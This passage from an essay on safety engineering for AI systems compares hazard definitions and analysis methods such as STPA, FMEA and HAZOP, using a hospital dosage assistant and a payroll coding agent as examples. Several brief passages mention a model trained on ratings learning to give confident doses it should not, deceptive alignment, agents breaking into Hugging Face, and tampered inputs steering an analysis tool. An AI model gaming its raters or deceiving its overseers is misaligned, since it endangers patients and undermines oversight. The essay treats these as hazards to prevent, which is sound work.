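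A direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is a claim about where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since they do not think training models to refuse is useless.

A more serious objection is that a model keeps its dangerous abilities wherever it is deployed. The hospital's ODD may permit only summaries, but if the underlying model can find exploitable flaws in software, anyone who gets past the interface can use that ability. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) proposes hard limits on what a model will do, even for someone who is trying to get around them. Developers would impose these limits by choosing the training data, changing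 the trained model and adding checks around it after release. According to the paper, the line is hard to draw because much knowledge has both good and bad uses. Even Bloomfield and Rushby count such abilities as possible hazards.

On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a would-be attacker's questions would be ordinary biology, and that the hard parts, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without infecting oneself, take place in a laboratory. This argument depends on how much help a model adds, which can change with each new model. They themselves want red-teaming to give early warning of new offensive abilities, which makes sense only if testers can learn something important from a model before they know who will use it.

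The two sides are mostly talking about different properties. A commenter under the AI-safety forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* observed that a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not anyone has written a safety standard for it. That is right, but the example depends on the rod being in a car. The rod has a breaking strength even on a shelf, but whether it is safe depends on whether the car overloads it. A model's abilities are like the rod's strength, in that developers can measure them, imperfectly, before anyone has chosen a use.

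To assess a model's most severe abilities, an analyst needs to know very little about how it will be used. If a model could give anybody workable instructions for starting a pandemic, an analyst could condemn it knowing only that it was available to the public. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such findings about a model's abilities lack a context of use. Developers could partly meet this objection by writing down the context they assume, including who has access, with what tools and behind which safeguards.

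They cannot assume much about a model with *open weights*, whose trained numerical values anyone can download and run. The hospital could set limits on its own copy, but nobody can impose them on other people's copies. With a closed model, the developer can watch for malicious use and suspend accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is far easier than building safety into the model. Before releasing open weights, a developer therefore has to consider people who will deliberately remove the safeguards.

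Narayanan and Kapoor would judge such a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. With a larger group of researchers, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The finding on software flaws applies to models from early 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer could not rely on it today.

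### Dividing the analysis between developer and deployer

A workable compromise is to split the analysis between the developer and the deployers. The developer analyses what it controls: the training data, trained model, standard filters, access rules and updates. Each *deployer*, an organisation that puts the model to a particular use, writes an operational design domain (ODD) for that use and analyses the whole system around the model. This fits Khlaaf's demand for a separate risk assessment for every intended use, and her concession that tests of a model's capabilities may have to come first. A developer that runs agents on its own computers, even in a test, is also a deployer and needs an ODD for that use.

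Manufacturers that buy parts from other companies face the same problem. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how a manufacturer can build its safety argument on those of its suppliers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* makes the link strict by having each layer of a system assume what the previous layer guarantees. For example, if the developer guarantees the model's accuracy on typed notes in English, the hospital may rely on that accuracy only if it gives the model no other kind of input.

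For this to work, information has to pass in both directions:

| From developer to deployer | From deployer to developer |
|---|---|
| The conditions in which the developer tested the model, with the results | The intended use and its limits |
| Known failures, and conditions that nobody has tested | Who reads the output and what they can check it against |
| Dangerous abilities, and which safeguards survive if the deployer modifies the model | Failures and near misses in use |
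| Notice of each update, with what changed | Uses that have drifted outside the ODD |

Khlaaf would attach the ODD to every claim that changes hands, since a claim may be true only within its stated scope. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, proposes a suitable format, which she calls a *credential*. Each entry in a credential records an attribute, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. With invented figures, the summariser's credential might contain these two:

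- summaries that omit a current drug; 1 in 400; high credibility; developer's test on typed English notes
- summaries that omit a current drug; unknown; no credibility; nobody has tested scanned letters

The second entry is at least as useful to the hospital as the first, because it gives a reason to keep scanned letters out until someone has tested them. The hospital can add a third entry from a trial on its own ward. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to provide software interfaces that let the people who own a risk access this kind of evidence and connect their own checks.

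Even developers who share information freely can leave out something important. Shaw recalls a 1995 report by Garlan and colleagues, who tried to build a system out of components designed for reuse. The components came with documentation written in good faith, but several of them were built to control the program's main loop, and only one could. The components' developers had not mentioned this because they did not know it would cause a conflict. Similarly, the developer of a language model cannot know which of the model's behaviors will matter on a hospital ward.

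Shaw also reports that fixing a bug can cause trouble when users have already compensated for it. For example, if the hospital had instructed the summariser to add extra warnings because the old version gave too few, an update that fixed the fault could give doctors far too many.

Some harms are not visible to any single deployer. A hospital might reasonably tolerate a rare omission that its doctors usually catch. But if a thousand hospitals use the same model, one faulty update can cause the same omission in all of them overnight, and no single hospital's analysis covers that. An attacker could also split a task across several services so that each handles only a harmless-looking piece. The developer is better placed to notice such patterns, provided the deployers report back and the weights are not open.

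The division of labour is impossible when there is no separate deployer. A doctor whose hospital has not bought a summariser can paste her patient's notes into a public chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot is both developer and deployer, and it intends the chatbot for almost any use. Khlaaf's rule would require a risk assessment for every application, and nobody could complete them all. The company can assess the most dangerous uses, forbid some of them and watch for others. But it probably has not considered what happens when a midwife's letter is missing from the notes, or whether this doctor will go back and read the originals.

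## Defining a hazard: a state of the system or a source of harm

After describing a system and its operating conditions, analysts list its hazards. The list depends on whether they define a hazard as a state of the system, such as a garage door coming down with someone beneath it, or as a source of harm, such as the heavy door itself. For an AI model, the definition can determine whether a dangerous ability counts as a hazard.

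### Definitions in use

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that "will lead to a loss" in some worst-case environment. (STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method of looking for hazards in how people and machines control a system.) By this definition, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from the nearest town. Leveson and Thomas call the release the hazard because they draw the system's boundary around the parts that engineers can control, which excludes the wind.

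ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses the same wording in its entry *hazard* (2013). According to a note in that entry, people may name a hazard after its origin or after the harm they expect, as in "toxic hazard" or "drowning hazard".

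Other definitions fall between these two. Khlaaf defines hazards as "conditions that can result in a system producing harm or undesirable effects". Unlike Leveson and Thomas's, these need not be conditions of the whole system, so a gap in the training data could qualify. She recommends building AI risk frameworks on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard. *Hazards, Mishap, and Risk*, which uses the previous edition's terms, defines a hazard as "a potential condition that can result in a mishap or accident". ISO 45001, a workplace safety standard, includes both senses. *Hazard*, a glossary page from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the standard's definition of a hazard as a source of injury and ill health, along with a note that hazards can also include hazardous situations.

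Some writers in both AI research and safety engineering define a hazard as a source of harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term this way when the chemical plant in their example lowers the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the side of safety engineering, adopt the wording of Guide 51. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, instead applies Leveson's definition, in which a hazard is a state of the system, to frontier AI. He associates the source definition with traditional methods that look for harm from failed components. That is a little unfair, because something can be a "potential source of harm" without failing, as a swimming pool is a drowning hazard even when every part of it works.

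Safety engineers were arguing about how to define a hazard long before they argued with AI researchers. Ladkin, who studies the causes of accidents, examined Leveson's 1995 definition, under which a hazard, together with conditions in the environment, leads "inevitably" to an accident. He tested it on a toy world of three objects. Each object can change at random from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but never back. The first two objects are the system, which starts at 1-1, and the third is its environment. A loss occurs when the three objects are at 1-2-3.

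The system is therefore in a hazardous state when its two objects read 1-2, because the environment only has to reach 3 for a loss to occur. But if the environment reaches 3 while the system still reads 1-1, the system's next step can cause the loss without passing through the hazardous state. By Ladkin's figures, the chance of a loss is 49 in 162, or about 30%, and about four-fifths of that comes from this direct route.

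Ladkin concludes that defining risk through hazards alone is seriously misleading. He is right about calculating risk, but his example is a much weaker objection to using hazards in design. Every loss in his toy world requires the system to read 1-2, so a designer can prevent all of them by making that combination impossible. However, the designer can't count on a warning period between the hazard and the harm.

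Ladkin also points out that drivers use the word differently again, for things in the car's surroundings, such as a pothole or a child chasing a football into the road. Either could cause an accident if the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, but not if it is crawling. He thinks analysts have to consider both the surroundings and the state of the car, and that it matters little which they call the hazard. John McDermid, another specialist in software safety, told him that no precise definition was possible. Ladkin replied that finding hazards would then be an art, and that its practitioners would need reliable guidelines, which might as well serve as the definition.

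### A dosage assistant in a hospital pharmacy

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to answer dosage questions. A pharmacist types in the drug and the patient's age and weight, and the model replies with a dose. The pharmacist enters it in the prescribing system, and a nurse gives the patient that dose. The loss to prevent is a patient's injury or death.

| | Hazard as a source of harm | Hazard as a state of the system |
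|---|---|---|
| Main entry | The model, which can state a wrong dose | The prescribing system holds a wrong dose, and nobody will independently check it before the patient receives it |
| Other likely entries | The drugs; an out-of-date dosing guide that the model reads | A patient is waiting for an urgent drug that the pharmacy has not released |
| System boundary | The model and whatever it reads | The model, the pharmacist, the prescribing system and the ward |
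| Controls that come to mind | A more accurate model; refusals for high-risk drugs; no model at all | A compulsory second check; dose limits based on weight; a block on unchecked doses |
| Who would act | Mostly the supplier | Mostly the hospital |

Listing states also helps the analyst protect patients from mistakes that don't involve the model. A pharmacist who mistypes a dose puts the prescribing system in the same state as a model that outputs a made-up one, and the same second check can catch both. An analyst who lists sources could easily miss the urgent drug, because the patient is harmed by not getting it. The second check could also cause that harm if the only person qualified to do it has gone home.

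The analyst who lists sources of harm has a different advantage. She looks at the model rather than the path of a prescription, so she is more likely to ask what else the model could do. For example, a staff member who wanted to poison someone could ask it which drug would go unnoticed, and the answer would never pass through the prescribing system.

Analysts who agree that a hazard is a source of harm may still disagree about which source to record. ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, includes incorrect information among its examples of hazards. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* objects that information can't harm anyone directly and belongs in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Many companies use narrower definitions for this reason. On the narrow view, the hazard in the pharmacy is the drug, which was there before the hospital bought any software. The model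 is a new way for the drug to reach the wrong patient, or the right patient in the wrong amount.

ISO 14971 has a separate term, *hazardous situation*, for circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. This is close to Leveson's hazard but requires exposure. If a plant releases toxic gas and the wind blows it away from everybody, the plant is in a hazardous state in her sense, though no person is in a hazardous situation. Engineers who define a hazard as a source of harm can therefore reach much the same result as Leveson if they also identify the hazardous situations. A list that stops at "the model can state a wrong dose" omits that step, so the hospital still doesn't know what to prevent.

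### What states are good for

Designers can often make a state impossible, or at least detect it. In *FSTPA-I*, a formal framework for the part of STPA that identifies hazards, engineers list the variables that describe the system, the values each variable can take, the timing of control actions and the safety constraints. Much of the analysis then consists of checking combinations, which software can help with.

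A simple version for the pharmacy might have three variables: whether the dose is right, whether a second person has checked it, and whether the system has released it to the ward. These give eight combinations, and only one of them (wrong, unchecked and released) is the hazard. The software can detect whether somebody has recorded a check, but not whether the dose is right. The designers therefore forbid both combinations in which the system has released an unchecked dose, including the harmless one where the dose is right. This delays some correct doses, but software can enforce the rule on every prescription. The rule still works after the supplier updates the model, but not if the second person checks the dose by asking the same model again.

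Wording a hazard as a state of the system can be difficult. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming individual components, because that makes it easy to overlook other causes. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which does not specify what makes the state hazardous, and suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Mylius treats the whole AI company as the system, and one of his hazards is that an AI agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. This wording names one component, so it leaves out the case where an employee unknowingly forwards the same data in a report that the agent wrote. "Sensitive data can leave the company without approval" would cover both cases.

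The pharmacy's main entry has a similar gap, because a patient can receive a wrong dose that nobody entered in the prescribing system. For example, a nurse might phone the pharmacy, hear the pharmacist read out the model's answer, and give the injection. A better entry would be "a patient is about to receive a wrong dose that nobody has independently checked". This covers the phone call, but the prescribing software can no longer detect every case, and the hospital has to train its staff not to take doses over the phone.

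### What sources are good for, and "hazardous capabilities"

Defining a hazard as a source of harm suits things that stay dangerous wherever they go, such as toxic chemicals and pathogens. A company that sells chlorine doesn't know every building where its customers will store it, so it can't list the hazardous states of those buildings, but it can put a warning on the cylinder. Dangerous knowledge is similar, since instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous in a notebook as on a web page. Thinking about sources also encourages people to ask whether they could remove the source altogether, for example by leaving certain documents out of a model's training data.

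AI developers who write about "hazardous capabilities" use the word in this sense, to mean a source of harm. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is a potential source of harm, as is a pathogen in a freezer. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that such a finding is not a hazard therefore holds only under the other engineering sense, in which a hazard is a state of the system. Under Guide 51, the developer has identified a hazard but must still work out what events could follow, how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.

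Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, the capability alone usually doesn't qualify as a hazard. An aircraft in flight, for example, can lead to a loss if the weather is bad enough, but they don't count it as a hazard because flying is what aircraft are for, and a hazard has to be a state that people want to prevent. *Definitions and Terminology*, an engineering glossary, gives the same example as a problem for definitions based on states. According to its commentary, how to exclude such routine states properly still needs research. Leveson and Thomas exclude them by judgement, which works for aircraft because everybody agrees that they should fly.

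People agree less about AI models. A general ability to answer chemistry questions is like an aircraft in flight, since students and chemists want it. But a developer could reasonably treat "the public has access to a model that can design nerve agents" as a state to prevent. Unlike "hazardous capability", this wording includes access, and it suggests more controls. The developer can remove the ability, restrict who uses the model, or block the answers.

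A list of hazardous capabilities also omits harms caused by a lack of ability. The pharmacy's model endangers patients because it sometimes does its task badly. Even if a developer tested it for every dangerous skill in the literature and found none, a misplaced decimal point could still kill a patient.

### Hazardous events and threat models

Guide 51 also uses the term *hazardous event* for an event that can cause harm. ISO/IEC (2014) introduced it to replace "harmful event", which is sensible because a gas release may end without injuring anyone. IADC Lexicon's *Hazardous Event*, from the offshore drilling industry, describes it as the incident in which a hazard is realised, such as a fire or a loss of buoyancy. A note in Electropedia's *hazardous event* (2013) includes events that take place over an extended period.

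Feakins and colleagues suggest that a hazardous event is analogous to what AI-safety researchers call a "threat model". The analogy helps readers move between the two literatures, since both terms refer to something that could happen. But a threat model normally contains more than an event. In computer security, it describes what an attacker wants, how he could get in and which weaknesses he could use. In *此安全非彼安全*, a bilingual paper on translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese, Zhao (2026) writes that safety engineers study hazards, hazardous states and accident scenarios, while security engineers study assets, threats, vulnerabilities and attack surfaces.

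Khlaaf also argues that safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while threat modelling does the reverse. She therefore considers threat modelling unsuitable as the main way to measure the harm a model might do, although a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one.

In the pharmacy, a hazardous event might be that the ward receives ten times the correct dose. In one threat model, a dismissed employee who can still edit the dosing guide moves a decimal point. The AI model could also misplace the decimal point on its own. An analyst who collects only threat models may overlook this second case because it involves no attacker. If she records only the event, she may forget that the employee, unlike a random error, will look for another way in after the hospital closes his account. She should list the event once and put both causes under it.

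Feakins and colleagues ask for clear and consistent definitions of hazards, but they don't keep to their own. In their case study, they call both deceptive alignment and the ability to help people build weapons "hazardous events", though elsewhere in the paper they call deceptive alignment a hazard. Under their definitions, the ability to help build weapons is a hazard, because a model can have it without anything happening. The hazardous event would be the model giving someone working instructions. The distinction between a hazard and a hazardous event affects the choice of controls. Developers can reduce the ability by filtering training data, while stopping the event may take a filter on the model's answers.

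### Whether a misspecified goal has to do enough damage

A model has a misspecified goal when its developers train it towards something other than what they want. Feakins and colleagues regard this as a well-established hazard, but note that some of the frontier safety literature covers only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, are concerned with "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only above such a threshold, or only in a superintelligent model that is scheming against people, and, if so, who decides this.

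Suppose the pharmacy's supplier trained its model on users' ratings, and busy pharmacists rated answers with a single clear number highest. The model learned to give a number even when it should have told them to look the drug up. If a hazard is a source of harm, this misspecified goal is a hazard as soon as training ends, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. If a hazard is a state of the system, the goal is a cause of the hazard, which is still a wrong dose that nobody has checked. Neither definition sets a minimum amount of damage or requires the model to be superintelligent or to scheme.

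Thresholds do belong in the choice of losses. In the 1995 definitions that Ladkin examined, an accident has to cause at least "a specified level of loss", which people have to specify. Analysts with little time may reasonably concentrate on catastrophes, but they should say that they have left out smaller losses, as Leveson and Thomas advise for any exclusion. They should not imply that a misspecified goal is harmless when it causes less than a billion dollars in losses. Small harms can also be evidence of larger dangers. If the supplier trains its autonomous agents on the same kind of ratings, the pharmacy's wrong doses are an early warning about those agents, which a developer who recorded only catastrophes would miss.

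Leveson and Thomas say that stakeholders choose which losses to consider before the analysis begins, and that management, government regulations or customers may define them. This works fairly well for a hospital, where patients have representatives and regulators already treat their deaths as losses. It works less well for a frontier model, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not the developer's customers and may live under another government. Without a regulator, the developer's managers choose the threshold by default. Outsiders can at least ask them to publish it, along with the losses they excluded.

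### A test for entries in a hazard list

Under either definition, analysts can test any entry in a hazard list by asking when the system is in the state described and who could bring it out of that state.

"The ward has an unchecked dose" counts as a hazard in the sense of a system state, because the software can detect when it is true and a pharmacist can end it by recalling the dose. "The model can state a wrong dose" is true for as long as the model is switched on. It should stay in the analysis as a source of harm, but somebody still has to write down the states it can lead to. "The model has a misspecified goal" is harder to classify, because often nobody can tell when it is true. It belongs among the causes, and the analysis should name the supplier as the one who could retrain the model.

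For some entries, the developer's control over the hazard changes with time. One example is "anyone can download a model that gives workable instructions for making a pathogen". Testers can find out, imperfectly, whether a model can give such instructions, and before release the developer can keep the system out of this state by not publishing the weights. Once other people have copied the weights, nobody can take the system out of that state.

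## Choosing a hazard analysis method for machine learning

A hospital that wants to list the hazards of its pharmacy's dosage assistant can choose from several established methods. Engineers developed some of them for parts that, unlike language models, wear out. The choice therefore depends largely on whether a method addresses random or systematic failures.

A *random failure* comes from physical wear or chance. For example, the contacts of a relay, an electrically operated switch, eventually stick. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 relays for 1,000 hours and two stick, it can estimate a rate of two failures per million hours. Engineers can then work out when to replace relays, or put two in series so that either one can cut the power. If the relays fail independently, both will rarely stick at once.

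A *systematic failure* comes from the design itself. Khlaaf quotes the car industry standard ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can eliminate the cause. One of her examples is a program in which two processes wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Every copy of the program has this flaw, so a backup fails in the same circumstances as the original.

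Learned behaviour belongs with design flaws, although it can look random. The pharmacy's model may answer the same question differently on different days, and its supplier can measure how often it is wrong on test questions. But its error rate in use depends on what pharmacists ask. Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 questions overall but half the time on questions about premature babies, because it learned to dose adults. If the hospital opens a ward for premature babies, the error rate jumps even though the model hasn't changed. A second copy of the model would make many of the same mistakes.

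### Five methods

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list a system's parts, functions or process steps and ask how each could fail. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe it in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. (The paper prints the detection scale in reverse, which would rank the easiest failures to detect higher.) The ranking needs care because a nuisance scored 4, 4 and 4 gets 64, which puts it above a fatal failure scored 10, 2 and 2, which gets 40.

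*Fault tree analysis* starts from one unwanted event, such as a patient receiving ten times the right dose. Analysts work backwards through its causes, marking where any one cause is enough and where several must occur together. If they know how probable the causes are, they can calculate the probability of the event. Suppose a wrong dose enters the prescribing system once in 1,000 prescriptions, and the second check misses one wrong dose in 100. The calculated probability is then 1 in 100,000 if the two failures are independent. But if the second pharmacist checks the dose by asking the same model, the failures are not independent, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000.

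Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). A team goes through a plan of the process and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each flow. In a chemical plant, "more" might mean too much pressure in a pipe. In the model's answer to the pharmacist, "more" means an overdose, and "late" might mean that it appears after she has opened the next patient's record. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation, and doesn't need failure rates to do so.

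In STPA, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, from the supplier down to the ward. For each command, they ask when giving it would be dangerous and when not giving it would be. They then write constraints, such as "the system must not release an unchecked dose", and scenarios in which people or machines could violate them. Nothing has to break in these scenarios. For example, a pharmacist might release a dose because a colleague has ticked it, even though the colleague did so only to clear the queue.

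*Security threat modelling* produces a list of possible attacks and the defences against them. Some teams also score the attacks. DREAD, for instance, rates an attack on the damage it does, how easy it is to repeat, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects and how easy it is to find the weakness it exploits. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates individual software flaws from 0 to 10.

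| Method | Analysts start with | They ask | They produce | They can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts, functions or steps | How could this fail, and with what effect? | A ranked list of failures | Harm when every part works |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Which causes, alone or together, produce it? | A diagram of causes, sometimes with a probability | Causes that are not independent |
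| HAZOP | A plan of the intended flows | What if there is more, less, none, or it comes late? | A table of deviations and safeguards | Harm when the flow is exactly as intended |
| STPA | A diagram of controllers and what they control | When would this command, or its absence, be dangerous? | Constraints, and scenarios that violate them | How probable each scenario is |
| Threat modelling | Assets and entry points | Who could attack, and how? | Attacks and defences | Accidents without an attacker |

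### Khlaaf's objections to FMEA and security scores

Khlaaf calls FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. She classes them as hardware techniques that rely on measurements of random failures, so using them to measure a model's safety does not reveal the design problems that cause systematic failures. They also focus on broken parts and miss harm that arises when working parts interact. She suspects that the term "software FMEA" misled some AI researchers, because it usually applies to industrial controllers and programmable chips, which AI developers would be unlikely to call software.

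Khlaaf also objects to security scores. Some AI researchers have proposed bug bounties, in which outsiders report harms and somebody ranks the reports with a system like DREAD. She replies that such scores are subjective, and that DREAD and CVSS rate individual vulnerabilities instead of examining the design. The scores also fit accidents badly because they partly measure how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, and there is no attacker when the pharmacy's model misplaces a decimal point.

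Her argument about failure rates is a reason not to calculate a number, but an analyst could still fill in the worksheet. FMEA scores are often judgements, and a pharmacist can list the ways an answer could be wrong without knowing how often each occurs. The argument about interactions is stronger because it applies even to an FMEA without numbers. A list of broken parts would not include the toddler crawling under a garage door's sensor beam, because no part has broken.

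Khlaaf's criticism about subjectivity also applies to her own framework, which has analysts rate the likelihood and severity of each hazard. Those ratings will be partly guesswork because, as she concedes, nobody can quantify the failures of machine-learning models as engineers do for control equipment.

### Whether FMEA still has a place

Two years later, Khlaaf and Myers West complained that AI labs were replacing well-established safety activities, such as HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA, with red-teaming. Khlaaf seems to be defending the techniques she had rejected.

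The two positions are compatible if the techniques apply to parts of a larger system. In 2023 Khlaaf wrote that FMEA covers component defects and belongs inside a broader framework that covers the whole system's behaviour. She also noted that engineers use FMEA and fault trees on control equipment to set safety integrity levels, graded targets for how reliably a safety function must work. The 2025 paper places FMEA and fault trees inside a safety case for a complete system. A military system that includes a language model also has radios, sensors and power supplies, and FMEA suits all of these.

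This reading narrows each paper's claim. The 2023 verdict on "AI-based systems" can apply only to models, because an AI-based system also contains ordinary hardware. As for the 2025 complaint, labs aim much of their red-teaming at the model, where FMEA works worst, so they have not discarded a better tool for that job. They can still fairly be criticised for neglecting to analyse everything around the model.

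Analysts can still give the model a row in the worksheet by assuming that it will sometimes state a wrong dose. They can then record what would happen and who would notice, and leave the likelihood blank. A fault tree without probabilities is similarly useful because it shows whether a single wrong answer can reach a patient unchecked. Both uses fit Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component.

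### What happened when people tried the methods

Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, has studied FMEA and STPA with several groups of co-authors. In 2022, she and her co-authors interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, then ten discussing it with the participant. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the example for STPA was a new surgical technique.

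The participants welcomed the structure of both methods. They found that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model. STPA did, but it was less familiar and needed more coordination between teams. They also doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined application, or with many. One scientist said it was hard to separate a large model's functions because "the boundaries are not there anymore". This is a problem for FMEA, which starts by listing functions.

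Rismani and colleagues point out that these were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. The interviews are better evidence of how hard the methods would be to introduce than of how well they work. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

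Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried the methods themselves. In *Beyond the ML Model*, they carried out three FMEAs and three STPAs on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The analyses covered how training data is prepared, how the model is connected to other models, and how artists use it. To gather information, the researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models or managed their release. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

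Both methods revealed social and ethical harms as well as malfunctions without being modified, even though the analysts had little information about the model itself. Rismani and colleagues call the exercise illustrative and say they did not complete a full analysis with either method. The same person led all six analyses, so the study is weak evidence about which method finds more.

In a third study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three different kinds of AI system. One was a simple statistical model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, under development in Canada, learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a diabetic patient. The third was text-to-image software for drawing storyboards. From these cases they wrote a guideline called PHASE, which keeps the steps of STPA but adapts them in several ways:

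- Analysts draw the system's boundary around the processes of developing and using the model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.
- They allow a component's role to change. The sepsis warning is only advice until a hospital requires doctors to act on it, and from then on the software partly controls the doctor.
- They look for scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards.

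The paper calls this last kind of scenario unique to AI. That is an overstatement, because ordinary software is updated too, though retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The paper's best example of what STPA adds is a doctor who misdiagnoses a baby because she misreads the sepsis warning or trusts it too much. Someone who tested only the model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this hazard. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggests that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. None of the three systems was an AI agent.

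These studies show that people can apply the analyses to AI systems and identify plausible hazards, but they don't show that the analyses prevent harm. Mylius describes a pilot at Google that comes closer to measuring a benefit. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI, and preventable incidents are easier to recognise in hindsight.

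Mylius expects language models to take over a growing share of the analysis, which would make it cheaper but create new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a class of hazard analysis tools that use a language model. The hazards it identifies include a report being emailed while errors remain unresolved, and a tampered system description steering the analysis. Both can occur however good the model is, and developers can prevent them with ordinary software.

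### What the methods cannot explain

STPA works better than FMEA for systems in which nothing breaks, but it does not make a model less opaque. In STPA's last step, analysts ask why a controller might give a dangerous command. A pharmacist might order the wrong dose because she is tired or because her screen hides the patient's weight. If a model orders it, analysts may only be able to say that the model learned to give that dose.

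Khlaaf concedes this limit for engineering methods in general. Engineers apply stricter development techniques to ordinary software when more depends on it, though she notes that even these don't eliminate failures in complex programs. Many of the techniques don't work for models, and there she suggests extending the same discipline to *data lineage*, the record of where training data came from and what happened to it. For the pharmacy's model, such a record might show that nearly all the dosing examples concerned adults, but it would not show what the model had learned from them.

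### What AI-safety researchers now ask for

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They left out techniques developed for hardware reliability and thought that fault trees alone might be too simple for catastrophes with economic and political causes. Their position resembles Khlaaf's, but they cite her paper, so it is not fully independent support.

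Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommended" risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique (a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts), but only "encouraged" STPA. The ranking reflects their interest in catastrophes, for which few records exist. Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but an engineer can't use that estimate to decide which command to block. Koessler and Schuett reviewed the techniques without testing them on a system, and they warn that companies also need to test models for dangerous capabilities.

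Companies were slow to adopt any such technique. In September 2025 Mylius wrote that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of finding hazards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. They list "system safety assessment" among their research priorities. It covers both the technology and the organisation that runs it, including whether a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its model escalates the problem or plays it down. The contributors report that such audits are not common, and that AI developers do not yet widely use the structured techniques of nuclear safety and flight control. They also explain that testing a model is not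 enough, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst it could do.

A safety engineer would welcome most of this but question one definition. The contributors say these assessments evaluate whether a critical system continues to "function as intended" despite human error, insider threats or failed components. That definition misses harm from a system that is functioning as intended, such as a garage door that closes on a toddler because its safety beam is too high. The contributors partly address this gap by including harm from a system's interactions with society, but they don't specify which method an assessor should use.

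For the pharmacy, a small team could start by applying STPA to the whole path from the pharmacist's question to the patient's injection. Going by Rismani's experience, this would take a day or two once the team has gathered its information. HAZOP guide words would then help at each point where one person or program passes a dose to another. FMEA suits the label printer and the network connection, and the team can use a fault tree to test whether the second check is independent of the model. The team also needs a threat model for the dosing guide, because a dismissed employee may still be able to edit it.

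## Hazard analysis step by step: a coding agent

A fictional company sells payroll software to small firms. It lets a language-model agent edit the software and release the changes to customers without waiting for a person to approve them. The analysis below, also fictional, illustrates how a team would carry out STPA, a method for finding hazards in how people and machines control a system. It follows the four steps in the *STPA Handbook*, but a real team would write many more entries.

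### Step 1: losses and hazards

The team first asks who has a stake in the system and what they could lose. The customers' employees have a stake even though they did not choose the software.

- L-1: People receive the wrong pay, or receive it late.
- L-2: Customers lose money.
- L-3: Outsiders obtain people's bank details.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which are system states that would lead to one of these losses in the worst conditions. Brackets show which losses each hazard can cause.

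- H-1: The system sends payments that differ from customers' orders (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The system cannot send payments when wages are due (L-1).
- H-3: People without permission can read bank details (L-3).

None of these mentions the agent, because a tired programmer could put the system in the same states.

The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes "the system must send exactly the payments that customers ordered". In case the system still sends a wrong payment, the team adds a second constraint that the company must detect the error and limit the loss.

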